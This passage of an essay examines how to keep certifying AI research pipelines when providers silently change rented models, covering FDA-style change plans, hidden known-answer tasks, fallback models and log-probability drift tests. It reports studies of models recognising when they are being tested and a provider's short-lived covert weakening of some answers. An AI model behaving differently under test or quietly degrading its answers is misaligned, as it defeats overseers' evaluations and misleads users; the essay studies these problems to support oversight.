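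| Change | Tier | Test | Pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt for choosing a statistical test | Focused retest | The 100 comparison and no-difference tasks | Neither group more than 5 below the old version | Keep the old prompt |
| New dated version of the main model | Full revalidation | All 200 tasks, plus 50 new planted-fault tasks | At least 150 of the 200; no group, including the new one, more than 5 below the old version | Stay on the old model while the provider serves it, then suspend the certificate |
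| New search tool for published papers | Focused retest | The 50 planted-fault tasks, plus searches for 100 known papers | No more than 5 below the old version; at least 95 papers found | Go back to the old tool |
| New grader inside the pipeline | Full revalidation | 100 stored reports, half with known errors, then all 200 tasks | Approves no more of the flawed reports than the old grader and rejects at most 5 more of the sound ones; then at least 150 tasks and no group more than 5 below | Keep the old grader |

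The retest for the prompt includes the no-difference tasks because careless wording could encourage the model to try several statistical tests until one gives a positive result. The plan must also define what counts as rewording. Adding to The AI Scientist's list of example datasets would not count, because it changes what the system studies.

The new model gets 50 extra tasks in case its training data included the answers to older ones. The limit for each group matters as much as the total. Suppose the new model gets 48 right on measurement, 47 on comparison and 39 on planted faults, but only 28 on the no-difference tasks. Its total is 162, two more than before, but it now reports a difference that isn't there in 22 of the 50 no-difference tasks, up from 12, so the limit of 5 stops the change.

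The research tasks in the search tool's retest all use planted faults, because a better search can't find their answers online. As with the cameras in FDA's skin-lesion example, the plan limits which replacements are approved in advance. It covers another index of scientific papers, but not a tool that can also search private code or run programs.

The grader in the table is a part of the pipeline that decides which reports to release, and the certifier can test it like any other part. The certifier also does its own grading when it marks the certification tasks. If it changes how it marks them, the old and new scores are no longer comparable, as in FDA's ventilator example, so the plan no longer applies and the pipeline needs a new certificate. The certifier's marking should also be independent. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026),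 FDA's discussion paper includes independence from both the device maker and the model developer among its principles for expert graders, and extends it to graders that are language models.

A margin of 5 tasks in 50 is loose enough to let through a real drop of several percentage points. A tighter margin would need more tasks or more runs, because otherwise an unchanged pipeline would often fail by chance. The plan should also require the operator to make one change at a time or, if two have to go together, to test the combination at the higher of their two tiers.

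### Whether a new model belongs on the list

The row for the new model is the hardest to defend. FDA asks makers to specify a few changes, and in most of its examples the maker retrains its own model for the same job. A new general-purpose model comes from another company, which may have changed its size, training and refusals all at once and may publish little about the changes. The operator can't describe such a change before it happens, so it is hard to see how anyone could approve it in advance.

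Regulators seem to share this doubt. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that an authorised plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement". According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), FDA concedes in its 2026 discussion paper that changes to generative AI may be difficult to specify fully in advance. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that pass marks should follow from a product's design requirements. FDA does not discuss how makers should write those requirements for a system whose outputs vary.

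A certifier can approve a test in advance without foreseeing the change it will be used to judge. A consultant at Innolitics described change control plans to an FDA committee in 2024 as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". In test-driven development, programmers write the tests before the code. FDA has suggested the same approach for devices built on generative AI. As Hall Render explains, a maker could use the original assessment as the baseline and retest the changed device on the same capabilities. The agency would also evaluate the finished device, not the model on its own. For a research pipeline, this means that even a very unfamiliar model is acceptable if the pipeline built on it still reaches the right conclusions.

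I find this reply mostly convincing, but it depends on the tasks catching the new model's mistakes. The certifier chose the tasks with the old model in mind, just as Chishti and colleagues wrote prompts around the failures they expected. FDA's discussion paper mentions a useful extra check called shadow deployment, in which a device works on real cases without affecting anyone's care. An operator could give the new model the same live research questions as the old one, keep its findings private, and have people review the cases where the two disagree. This takes human time, but only for a limited period.

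Another risk is that the operator will want to give a stronger model harder questions, which the certificate doesn't cover, however well the model does on the old tasks. FDA treats the monitor that learned to predict emergencies the same way.

For a new model, advance approval therefore requires about as much testing as the strict view. But the pass mark is set before anyone sees the new model's score, so an operator whose pipeline gets 148 can't argue that this is close enough to 150. Advance approval also saves the time the operator and the certifier would otherwise spend agreeing on a test, which matters when a provider gives four days' notice, as DeepSeek did in September. It reduces testing for smaller changes, such as rewording a prompt, which takes half the task runs of a full revalidation.

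Providers could make the plans work better by disclosing more. FDA is asking whether model developers would voluntarily file confidential information with the agency for device makers to cite, including commitments to announce updates. It acknowledges in the discussion paper that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". FDA also asks how makers should detect changes to a model they rent, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. Without a reliable way to detect changes, a plan can miss them however strict its pass mark is, because the operator runs the tests only after learning that something has changed.

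## Testing the running pipeline continuously, or checking its results instead

An operator who can't count on hearing about every change can test the running pipeline continuously. The certificate would last for a short period, and good scores during that period would extend it for another. Alternatively, the operator can check the pipeline's results instead of certifying a system that somebody else can alter.

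### How drug makers test a filling line

Some injectable drugs can't survive sterilisation in the vial, so staff have to fill the vials without letting any microbes in. The company checks whether they can do this by running an aseptic process simulation, the test Drapeau takes as his model. Staff fill vials with growth medium, and the company keeps the sealed vials in conditions where microbes multiply and looks for growth.

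Under PIC/S's *Annex 1 Manufacture of sterile medicinal products* (2023), a new process has to pass at least three simulations in a row. The company then normally repeats the simulation twice a year for each process, filling line and shift, and every operator takes part in at least one successful run a year. A significant change that may affect sterility, such as new equipment or more staff, calls for another simulation. The fixed schedule also means the process gets tested after changes that nobody reported.

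The simulation has to resemble real production, including shift changes, interruptions and the worst conditions likely on the line. Staff who step in to fix a problem may not discard more vials than they would in normal production, because that would be an obvious way to cheat. A typical run fills at least 5,000 to 10,000 vials, and one contaminated vial fails it. The company then quarantines whatever the line makes after the failure, investigates the cause, and reviews its records back to the last successful simulation. The company normally needs three clean runs in a row before production resumes.

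Even if none of 5,000 vials in a simulation shows growth, the true contamination rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,700, at the usual 95% confidence. PIC/S therefore does not accept the simulation as the main proof that a process works, and requires that proof to come from the design of the process, its controls, staff training and monitoring data. An equivalent test of a research pipeline would likewise only supplement change control.

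### Known-answer tasks hidden in real work

To test a running pipeline, the certifier would put unmarked known-answer tasks into the same queue as the real questions, without telling the operator's staff which they were. The certifier would score the answers, keep them from being published as findings, and apply a stop rule fixed in advance. Because the tasks pass through the current model, prompts, tools, graders and human steps, a fall in the score can reveal a fault in any of them. An operator can also monitor the provider's model directly, but that covers only one part of the pipeline.

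*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, tests its analysts with invented cases during their normal work. A separate quality team makes up names and addresses, takes case numbers from the police system, and sends the cases in through the police property room. It aims for 5% of each section's monthly casework. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these cases, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. The laboratory gave analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charged them a dollar for a wrong guess, then used their reasons to make later tests harder to recognise.

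The programme also found weaknesses that a test of the analysts alone would have missed. In one case, two people overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, and the laboratory added a third check.

Physicists have tested a whole research process in this way. In September 2010, LIGO, which runs gravitational-wave detectors in the United States, picked up what looked like two stars or black holes merging. The researchers knew a few colleagues might have secretly added a fake signal to the data, but they treated this one as real. They spent months analyzing it, wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. In March 2011 they opened a sealed envelope and learned the signal was fake.

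They had also got the type of one of the objects and its place in the sky wrong, because of bugs in the old software that had made the fake. Houston had a similar problem when its quality team contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations* describes a drug manufacturer whose simulations kept failing because the growth medium already contained a microbe small enough to pass through the filter. When a stop rule triggers, the certifier should therefore check the tasks as well as the pipeline, but the pipeline should stay stopped in the meantime.

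### How long a fault can run unseen

A filling line can stop at one contaminated vial because a good line contaminates almost none. The invented pipeline gets one known-answer task in five wrong even when it is working normally, so its stop rule has to count errors rather than stop it at the first one. Suppose it answers 100 real questions a week and the certifier adds 5 known-answer tasks, the same 5% as in Houston. Every ten weeks, the certifier scores a batch of 50 of these tasks and stops the pipeline if 17 or more are wrong. A pipeline that still gets 80% right would be stopped by chance in 1.4% of batches, or about once in 13 years.

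Now a silent update cuts the success rate to 70%. The pipeline gets 15 wrong in an average batch, which is still under the limit, and breaks the rule in only 32% of batches. If the fault starts at the beginning of a batch, it goes uncaught for about 32 weeks on average. In that time the pipeline answers about 3,200 real questions and gets about 320 more of them wrong than it would have without the update. A drop to 60% breaks the rule in 84% of batches, so it is caught after about 12 weeks on average. To catch a complete breakdown sooner, the certifier could add a rule to stop after six wrong answers in a row. A complete breakdown would trigger this rule in just over a week, and a healthy pipeline would almost never trigger it.

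Adding 20 known-answer tasks a week instead of 5 shortens the 32 weeks to 8. The number of real questions answered before the fault is caught depends on the share of known-answer tasks, not on the pipeline's speed. With 1,000 real questions and 50 known-answer tasks a week, the certifier would catch the 70% fault in about three weeks, but only after the same 3,200 answers.

The review after a stop is also harder than on a filling line. A pipeline that has dropped to 70% still passes about two batches in three, so the last pass does not prove that the pipeline was sound at the time. The certifier would have to find where the earlier scores began to fall and treat everything after that point as doubtful. Alternatively, the operator could hold back each batch of findings until its known-answer tasks have passed, which would delay some findings by up to ten weeks.

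### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Hidden tasks work only if the pipeline's models can't tell they are tests, and language models are good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of AI systems at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test between 76% and 89% of the time. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

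*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

These studies measured whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or behave differently when they do. But if a pipeline performs better on tasks it recognises as tests, its score will be too high. Similarly, in a 1977 study that Hundl and colleagues cite, forensic laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on samples they knew were tests. *Blind testing in firearms* argues for disguised tests because analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

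The best response is to build the tasks from real work. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had the model write the next reply. On three measures of test awareness, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Agents that use tools are harder to test this way, because their work depends on files and services that have since changed. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original code and records of past tool calls. A detector asked to pick the real piece of work from a pair then chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the imitating model didn't have the code and records, the detector chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time.

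A research certifier could do something similar with real questions that the operator once asked and that other researchers have since settled. The pipeline would get the files and papers as they stood when each question was first asked. This can work even if the model sometimes suspects a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that if test tasks and real tasks come from the same distribution, a model will suspect a test about equally often in both, so its behaviour on the tests is still representative.

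This answers much of the objection, but not for rare faults. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, and a certifier with 5 tasks a week has far less data. Their method also underestimated the rate of one fault in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21, apparently because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Questions that other researchers have already settled are also probably easier than the ones an operator most wants answered.

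### When the owner doesn't control the system

Drapeau points out that a vendor can change a hosted model's weights, hidden instructions, safety filters or servers on its own schedule. Change control assumes that the drug company controls the system, and Drapeau argues that it offers little protection when the company cannot observe the changes that should trigger it.

That is why he ties approval to a particular combination of person, system, version and use, so completing an AI course would not qualify someone in general. The use must also be narrow. Finding and summarising old investigations of manufacturing problems is one use, and working out the cause of a new problem is another, even with the same model and records.

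This doesn't fully solve the problem he starts from. The version is one of the four parts, so an unnoticed update undermines the qualification just as it undermines a certificate. His more useful point is that the less a company can establish about the model, the more it has to establish about the person who approves the output, who remains accountable when the vendor changes something.

FDA has already cited a company for failing to review AI output properly. Its warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), concerns a small Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs that used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. The company had also distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. The owner told inspectors she hadn't known she had to do this because, in the letter's words, the AI agent "never told you it was required".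 If the company resumes production with the help of AI, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI output.

The letter concerns a badly run company, where inspectors also found insects and filth, so it is weak evidence about how FDA would treat a careful one. But the duty it describes doesn't depend on which model the company used or whether the model had changed. The case also shows a limit of checking outputs. The agent had left something out, and a person who reads only what an agent wrote can't notice an omission without already knowing what should be there.

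### What reviewers miss

The main objection to relying on review, which Drapeau himself raises, is that people overlook errors. A reviewer sees a finished document with no reliable record of how the model produced it. People also tend to trust automated output too readily (automation bias).

His reply is to test whether reviewers, under realistic time pressure, can spot particular failures such as an invented reference, an unsupported claim about causes, or a fact the model has altered. A research operator could measure this by slipping reports with known errors into the reviewers' normal work, as Houston does with its analysts. Reviewers could also work out an answer before seeing the pipeline's. Houston's firearms section does this with some cases, hiding the first examiner's conclusions from the second. The two examiners initially disagreed in 8 of 40 such cases, and they settled every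 disagreement by discussion. This method takes as much human time as redoing the work, so it suits a sample of findings better than all of them.

Review also reduces the effect of a change without removing it. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the invented pipeline's wrong answers and reject none of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, 20 are wrong and reviewers catch 14, so 6 of the 86 released findings are wrong, or 7%. If the pipeline's accuracy then drops unnoticed to 70%, 30 answers are wrong and reviewers miss 9, so 9 of the 79 released findings are wrong, or 11%. An operator who relies on review alone would still want to know that the pipeline had got worse, and a rise in rejected findings might be the first sign.

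### Results that a computer can check

A program can review some results. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes both a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the theorem. Lecture notes from an MIT course describe the kernel as the only part that anyone must trust, and class everything else, including code written by language models, as "untrusted search". The kernel checks the finished proof in the same way even if a provider swaps the model halfway through, so this kind of result needs no certificate for the pipeline that produced it.

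Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people wanted. According to Lean's reference manual, a check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches its intended meaning and no imported library was written to subvert the check. Suppose a pipeline has to prove that every network of a certain kind is stable, but its formal definition accidentally describes networks that can't exist. The theorem is then vacuously true, so the kernel accepts the proof even though it shows nothing about the intended networks.

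Comparator, a tool listed on the Lean package site Reservoir, deals with part of this problem. A person writes the statement in one file, and the pipeline supplies its proof in another. Comparator checks that the pipeline proved the same statement the person wrote, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the Lean kernel accepts it. The person still has to write the statement correctly, but it is often only a few lines long even when the proof runs to thousands.

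Experimental research has no check as strong. Anyone with the code and enough computing power can rerun a training method from Chen and colleagues' pipeline and see whether it scores as reported, but that would not show whether the agent's explanation of why the method works is right. A finding that a model has no hidden fault is even harder to check, because a careless search of a faulty model can produce the same finding as a thorough search of a sound one.

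Li and colleagues ran into this difficulty. They write that test awareness has "no well-defined ground truth", so nobody can look up how well a model recognises tests. They had to choose which questions to put to each model, and using a fixed set lowered scores by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice of real conversations also mattered, because the identity of the model that had written them explained 11% of the variation in the ratings and could change which model came out ahead. Rerunning their code would give similar numbers but would not show whether these choices were right.

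Much of the invented pipeline's work is like this. Whether a model "abandons" a correct answer depends on how hard the user pushes and what the grader counts as giving in, and a reviewer has to judge each of those choices. If the pipeline also proved theorems, its certificate could leave out the computer-checked proofs and cover only the findings that rest on such choices.

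## Whether an operator can tell that a provider has changed the model

Suspension and advance approval both depend on the operator learning that something has changed. Changes are harder to notice in a rented model than in an ordinary software library, because the provider can change the model without renaming it. Chishti and colleagues point out that libraries have version numbers and that programmers choose when to adopt a new version.

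### What can change behind one name

A provider can change a model by replacing its weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek made ten documented releases in nineteen months under the single name deepseek-chat. A provider can also keep the same weights but store them at a lower numerical precision, which is cheaper to run. The paper looked at seven companies that host other developers' models and found that only Together AI published the precision it used.

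The serving software, which turns weights into text, can change with a new compiler or a move to different chips. The provider can also put a hidden prompt in front of the user's text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which a modified prompt reached users of xAI's model Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

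A router decides which servers, or which model, will handle a request. Safety filters are usually separate classifiers that read requests or answers and can block them or pass them to another model. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own service doesn't, so the same model can behave differently depending on who sells it.

Version pinning mainly protects against new weights. All nine model developers that Abraham and Bucknall scored offer dated or versioned model names, but none publishes anything that would let an outsider confirm that the weights, hidden prompt and filters behind a name are the ones the developer evaluated.

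### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but has extra safety classifiers. According to the launch announcement, these classifiers would redirect requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model by training on its outputs).

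The system card, a 319-page safety document, described a fourth area. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage. If a request was aimed at developing frontier language models, for example by building the systems that train them, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and the user would not find out. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Its methods included changing the prompt, using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity as it runs) and a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

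The protest began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert calling the policy "appalling" and the former White House adviser Dean Ball calling it "secret sabotage". The objection that matters most for a research pipeline comes from *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, which says that the line between frontier development and other AI research is blurry and that safety researchers could not tell whether their own projects would trigger the safeguards. Users also can't report false alarms they can't see, so Anthropic would have lost the complaints that had helped it make earlier filters more precise.

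Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for making the safeguard invisible. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one can be narrower, so the company could release the model quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. On 11 June it revised the *System Card* (2026), which now describes a visible fallback to an Opus model in this area too.

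The security argument has some force, because anyone trying to get around a filter learns much less from a slightly worse answer than from a visible refusal. But if an attacker can't tell a weakened answer from a normal one, an honest pipeline operator can't either, and would keep publishing findings as certified.

These safeguards were in place from the first day, so an operator could not have found them by looking for a later update. A certifier could have tested a pipeline on questions that never triggered them, and the operator could then have used it on questions that did. The small share of traffic affected is only slightly reassuring, because Anthropic expected the effect to be concentrated in a few organisations. A pipeline that designs training methods, like that of Chen and colleagues, comes closer to triggering the safeguards than most customers' work does, although Anthropic's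 stated target was narrower than research of that kind.

### When a weaker model answers openly

If the provider announces when it switches to a fallback model, the operator knows about the change, but some of the pipeline's answers still come from a model other than the certified one. In a comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one user described being moved to Opus 4.8 while trying to correct the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. The answers were good enough that the user would not have noticed the switch without a message announcing it.

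Suppose the invented pipeline gets 82% of its tasks right with its main model and 62% with the fallback. If a tenth of the certification tasks trigger a fallback, it scores 80%. If half of the operator's real questions do, the true rate is 72%, even though no part of the pipeline has changed. Published scores can have the same weakness. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8", so the ranking is for a mixture of the two models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic put the share of sessions with a fallback at under 5%, but that is an average over all customers.

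The practice has since spread. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* lists six models with classifiers that can decline a request, from Fable 5.1 to the small Haiku 5.5. When a classifier declines one, software that called the model directly normally gets a refusal that includes the policy area. One area is "frontier_llm", for help with developing competing AI models, and Anthropic warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. The operator can tell from the refusal that the certified model didn't answer.

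The operator can instead ask Anthropic to retry refused requests on another model. The operator can name up to three replacements or leave the choice to Anthropic, whose recommendations can change. An operator with a certificate should choose the replacements itself, because otherwise Anthropic controls part of the certified pipeline.

Each response records which model produced it, but the record is easy to misread. If a model refuses partway through a streamed answer, the replacement model continues from the text so far, and the start of the message still shows the original model's name. The operator has to read the handover marker or the usage record at the end. After a fallback, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the replacement for about an hour. Those answers have no handover marker, because no model refused them.

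Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, automatically records which model produced each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. It ignores the fallback setting, with a warning, when requests go through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service, so the same pipeline could return answers from a mix of models on one platform and refusals on another. A certifier should therefore fix the platform and the replacement models, test the replacements on the same tasks, and limit the share of answers that may come from them.

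### Faults that the provider missed

In 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software, and that the company saw no way the model could drift (Willison, 2024). Events in 2025 showed how a model could get worse without any change to its weights.

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began misrouting some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a version with a much longer context window. The fault affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, according to a summary of Anthropic's report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A load-balancing change on 29 August made it much worse, and 16% of requests went to the wrong servers in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.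 The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

Two other faults overlapped with this one, according to InfoQ (2025). From 25 August, a configuration error on some servers corrupted the output of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for four to nine days. For almost two weeks, a hidden compiler bug also affected which words Haiku 3.5 produced.

Anthropic's internal checks at first missed a drop in Claude's quality, and the company found the problems only after many users had complained (The Decoder, *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*). Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it had identified the causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first misrouted requests. The company said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). Complaints about quality aren't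 always caused by the model. In April 2026, Anthropic traced six weeks of them to changes in Claude Code that left the weights unaffected (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026).

A pipeline that used Sonnet 4 in August 2025 could have requested the right version throughout and still received some faulty answers. Hidden known-answer tasks would have been too slow to detect the fault. At five tasks a week, a batch of 50 takes ten weeks, so a fault that lasted a month would have ended before the certifier finished the first batch. To catch such faults in time, an operator needs a test that costs almost nothing and can run every hour.

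### Comparing samples of text

An operator can check a model from outside by collecting many of its answers and comparing them with answers from a trusted source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this using a measure of how similar two pieces of text are. It compares the typical similarity within each set of answers with the typical similarity between the two sets. If both sets come from the same model, these should be about equal, and a large gap suggests that the models differ.

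With about 10 answers per prompt, the test typically detected a distorted model 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. An operator can't get reference answers from the weights of Anthropic's or OpenAI's closed models, but it can use answers it collected from the same service at certification.

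*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried the test on models stored at lower precision. For the smaller model, the test detected the change less than 20% of the time, often no more than it would by chance. The paper also found large differences between unaltered copies of the same model, apparently because providers use different serving software. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also found that whether an outsider can detect lower precision depends on the model and the prompts used.

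### Comparing log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues' method uses the probabilities a language model computes as it writes. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Some services will return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities, along with the text. These carry much more information than the chosen token. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 55%, the model will usually still choose it, but the log probability shows the drop immediately.

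The values vary between identical requests, partly because servers process many users' requests together, so a simple check for equality would always fail. The method is therefore statistical:

1. The operator sends the same tiny prompt, the single letter "x", and asks for one token of output with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. It does this *N* times at certification and *N* times later.
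2. If a token is missing from one response's list, the operator gives it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
3. For each of the *n* tokens that appeared anywhere, the operator averages the log probability over the earlier responses and over the later ones.
4. The test statistic *S* is the average distance between these pairs of averages:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

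5. To see how large *S* would get by chance, the operator pools all 2*N* responses, splits them at random into two groups of *N* and calculates *S* again. It does this many times. The share of random splits with an *S* at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

For example, the averages for three tokens might be −0.4, −1.6 and −2.8 at certification and −0.5, −1.4 and −3.1 a month later. The distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so *S* is 0.2. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "earlier" and "later" are arbitrary, and random splits should often give an *S* that large. A permutation test checks whether they do. If only 3 splits in 1,000 give an *S* that large, the p-value is 0.003 and the operator can conclude that something changed.

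A one-letter prompt is enough because most changes, such as further training or lower precision, affect nearly all the weights and so shift the answer to almost any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, some with only one step of extra training. Their method, which uses log probabilities, scored 0.915 at telling altered models from originals, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and model equality testing scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $146 with model equality testing and $332 with the algebra questions.

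They then checked 189 commercial endpoints (each a particular model from a particular provider) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They raised an alarm only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An hourly test needs a strict rule because, at the usual 5% level, it would raise more than 400 false alarms a year for a model that never changed. The rule also made the monitoring much less sensitive than the laboratory test, since an *S* of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7.

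All but three of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had none, while Azure's four had two. This is mild evidence that an operator can trust some providers more than others to keep the same model behind a name, though small changes could have fallen below the detection threshold, and the sample did not include Anthropic's models. Nobody confirmed any of the suspected changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

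The method works only where a service returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of reachable endpoints did. Access can also disappear. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. A dishonest provider could recognise the one-letter requests and answer them with the old model.

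### Using prompts where two answers tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log probabilities. At the lowest randomness setting, a model should always choose its most likely token. For a few prompts, though, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny numerical differences between runs decide which one comes out. These prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, are very sensitive to changes in the model because a small shift in the weights breaks the tie and one of the tokens stops appearing.

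The operator sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer, called border inputs. It samples each of these 50 times as a reference. After that, it sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with the reference. If the model is equally likely to answer each prompt with either of two tokens, an unchanged model will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, so one such result is weak evidence of a change. The chance of all five prompts doing this at once is about 1 in 1,000 if the model hasn't changed.

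In laboratory tests, the method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best text-only alternative cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and saw lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice that on 29 January Together AI had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a newer, larger one. That match is better evidence than the earlier study's unconfirmed alarms, but it verifies only one case.

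Price alone shouldn't rule the method out for a stronger model. Fable 5 costs roughly four times as much per token as GPT-4.1, so the same checks would cost less than $10 a year if the model answered immediately. But the researchers left out expensive endpoints. Models like those in research pipelines also often reason before they answer, and if a service hides that reasoning, as Amazon did for two models in the study, the operator can't see the first token and the method fails.

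Neither method is good at finding a change that affects only some requests. If Anthropic's misrouting in early August 2025 had hit requests at random, a day of hourly checks would have had only about an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. It scores each answer by how unusual it would be for the claimed model. Honest changes in settings shift all the answers together, while substituting another model leaves a few answers that are unusual at any setting. But the operator needs the claimed model, or something close to it, to score the answers.

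Safeguards that respond to content are even harder to detect, because a test prompt such as the letter "x" will never trigger a filter for frontier AI development. To detect such a filter, an operator has to send real research tasks, and even then a clean result is limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers of well-known models, treats a pass on its tests as an absence of evidence of substitution, not as proof that the model is genuine.

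### When a change makes the research worse

Detecting a change does not show that the research got worse. In the best-known example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. In the first version of the study, its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took these drops as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

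Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that much of the drop came from how the researchers measured it. The June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks, which the test counted as a failure even if the program inside was fine. The first prime test used only prime numbers. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was really checking whether the numbers were prime. OpenAI also offered the two versions under separate names, so these weren't silent updates.

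The same change in a model can be harmless in one pipeline and serious in another. In a research pipeline whose scaffolding ran the model's code exactly as it arrived, the format would have made most programs fail in June, until somebody added a line to remove the marks.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, has a simple way to find the cases worth looking at. It measures the probability that two versions of a system handle the same request differently:

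$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\left[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here *x* is a request from a fixed test set, and *g* records what each version did with it, such as answering or declining. *D* can be above zero because of an improvement, so it is useful for picking out requests for a person to inspect. In the invented pipeline, *g* could record whether a task came out right. Suppose the pipeline gets 160 of 200 tasks right both before and after an alarm, but 12 tasks go from right to wrong and 12 go from wrong to right. The score is the same, but *D* is 12% because 24 of the 200 results changed.

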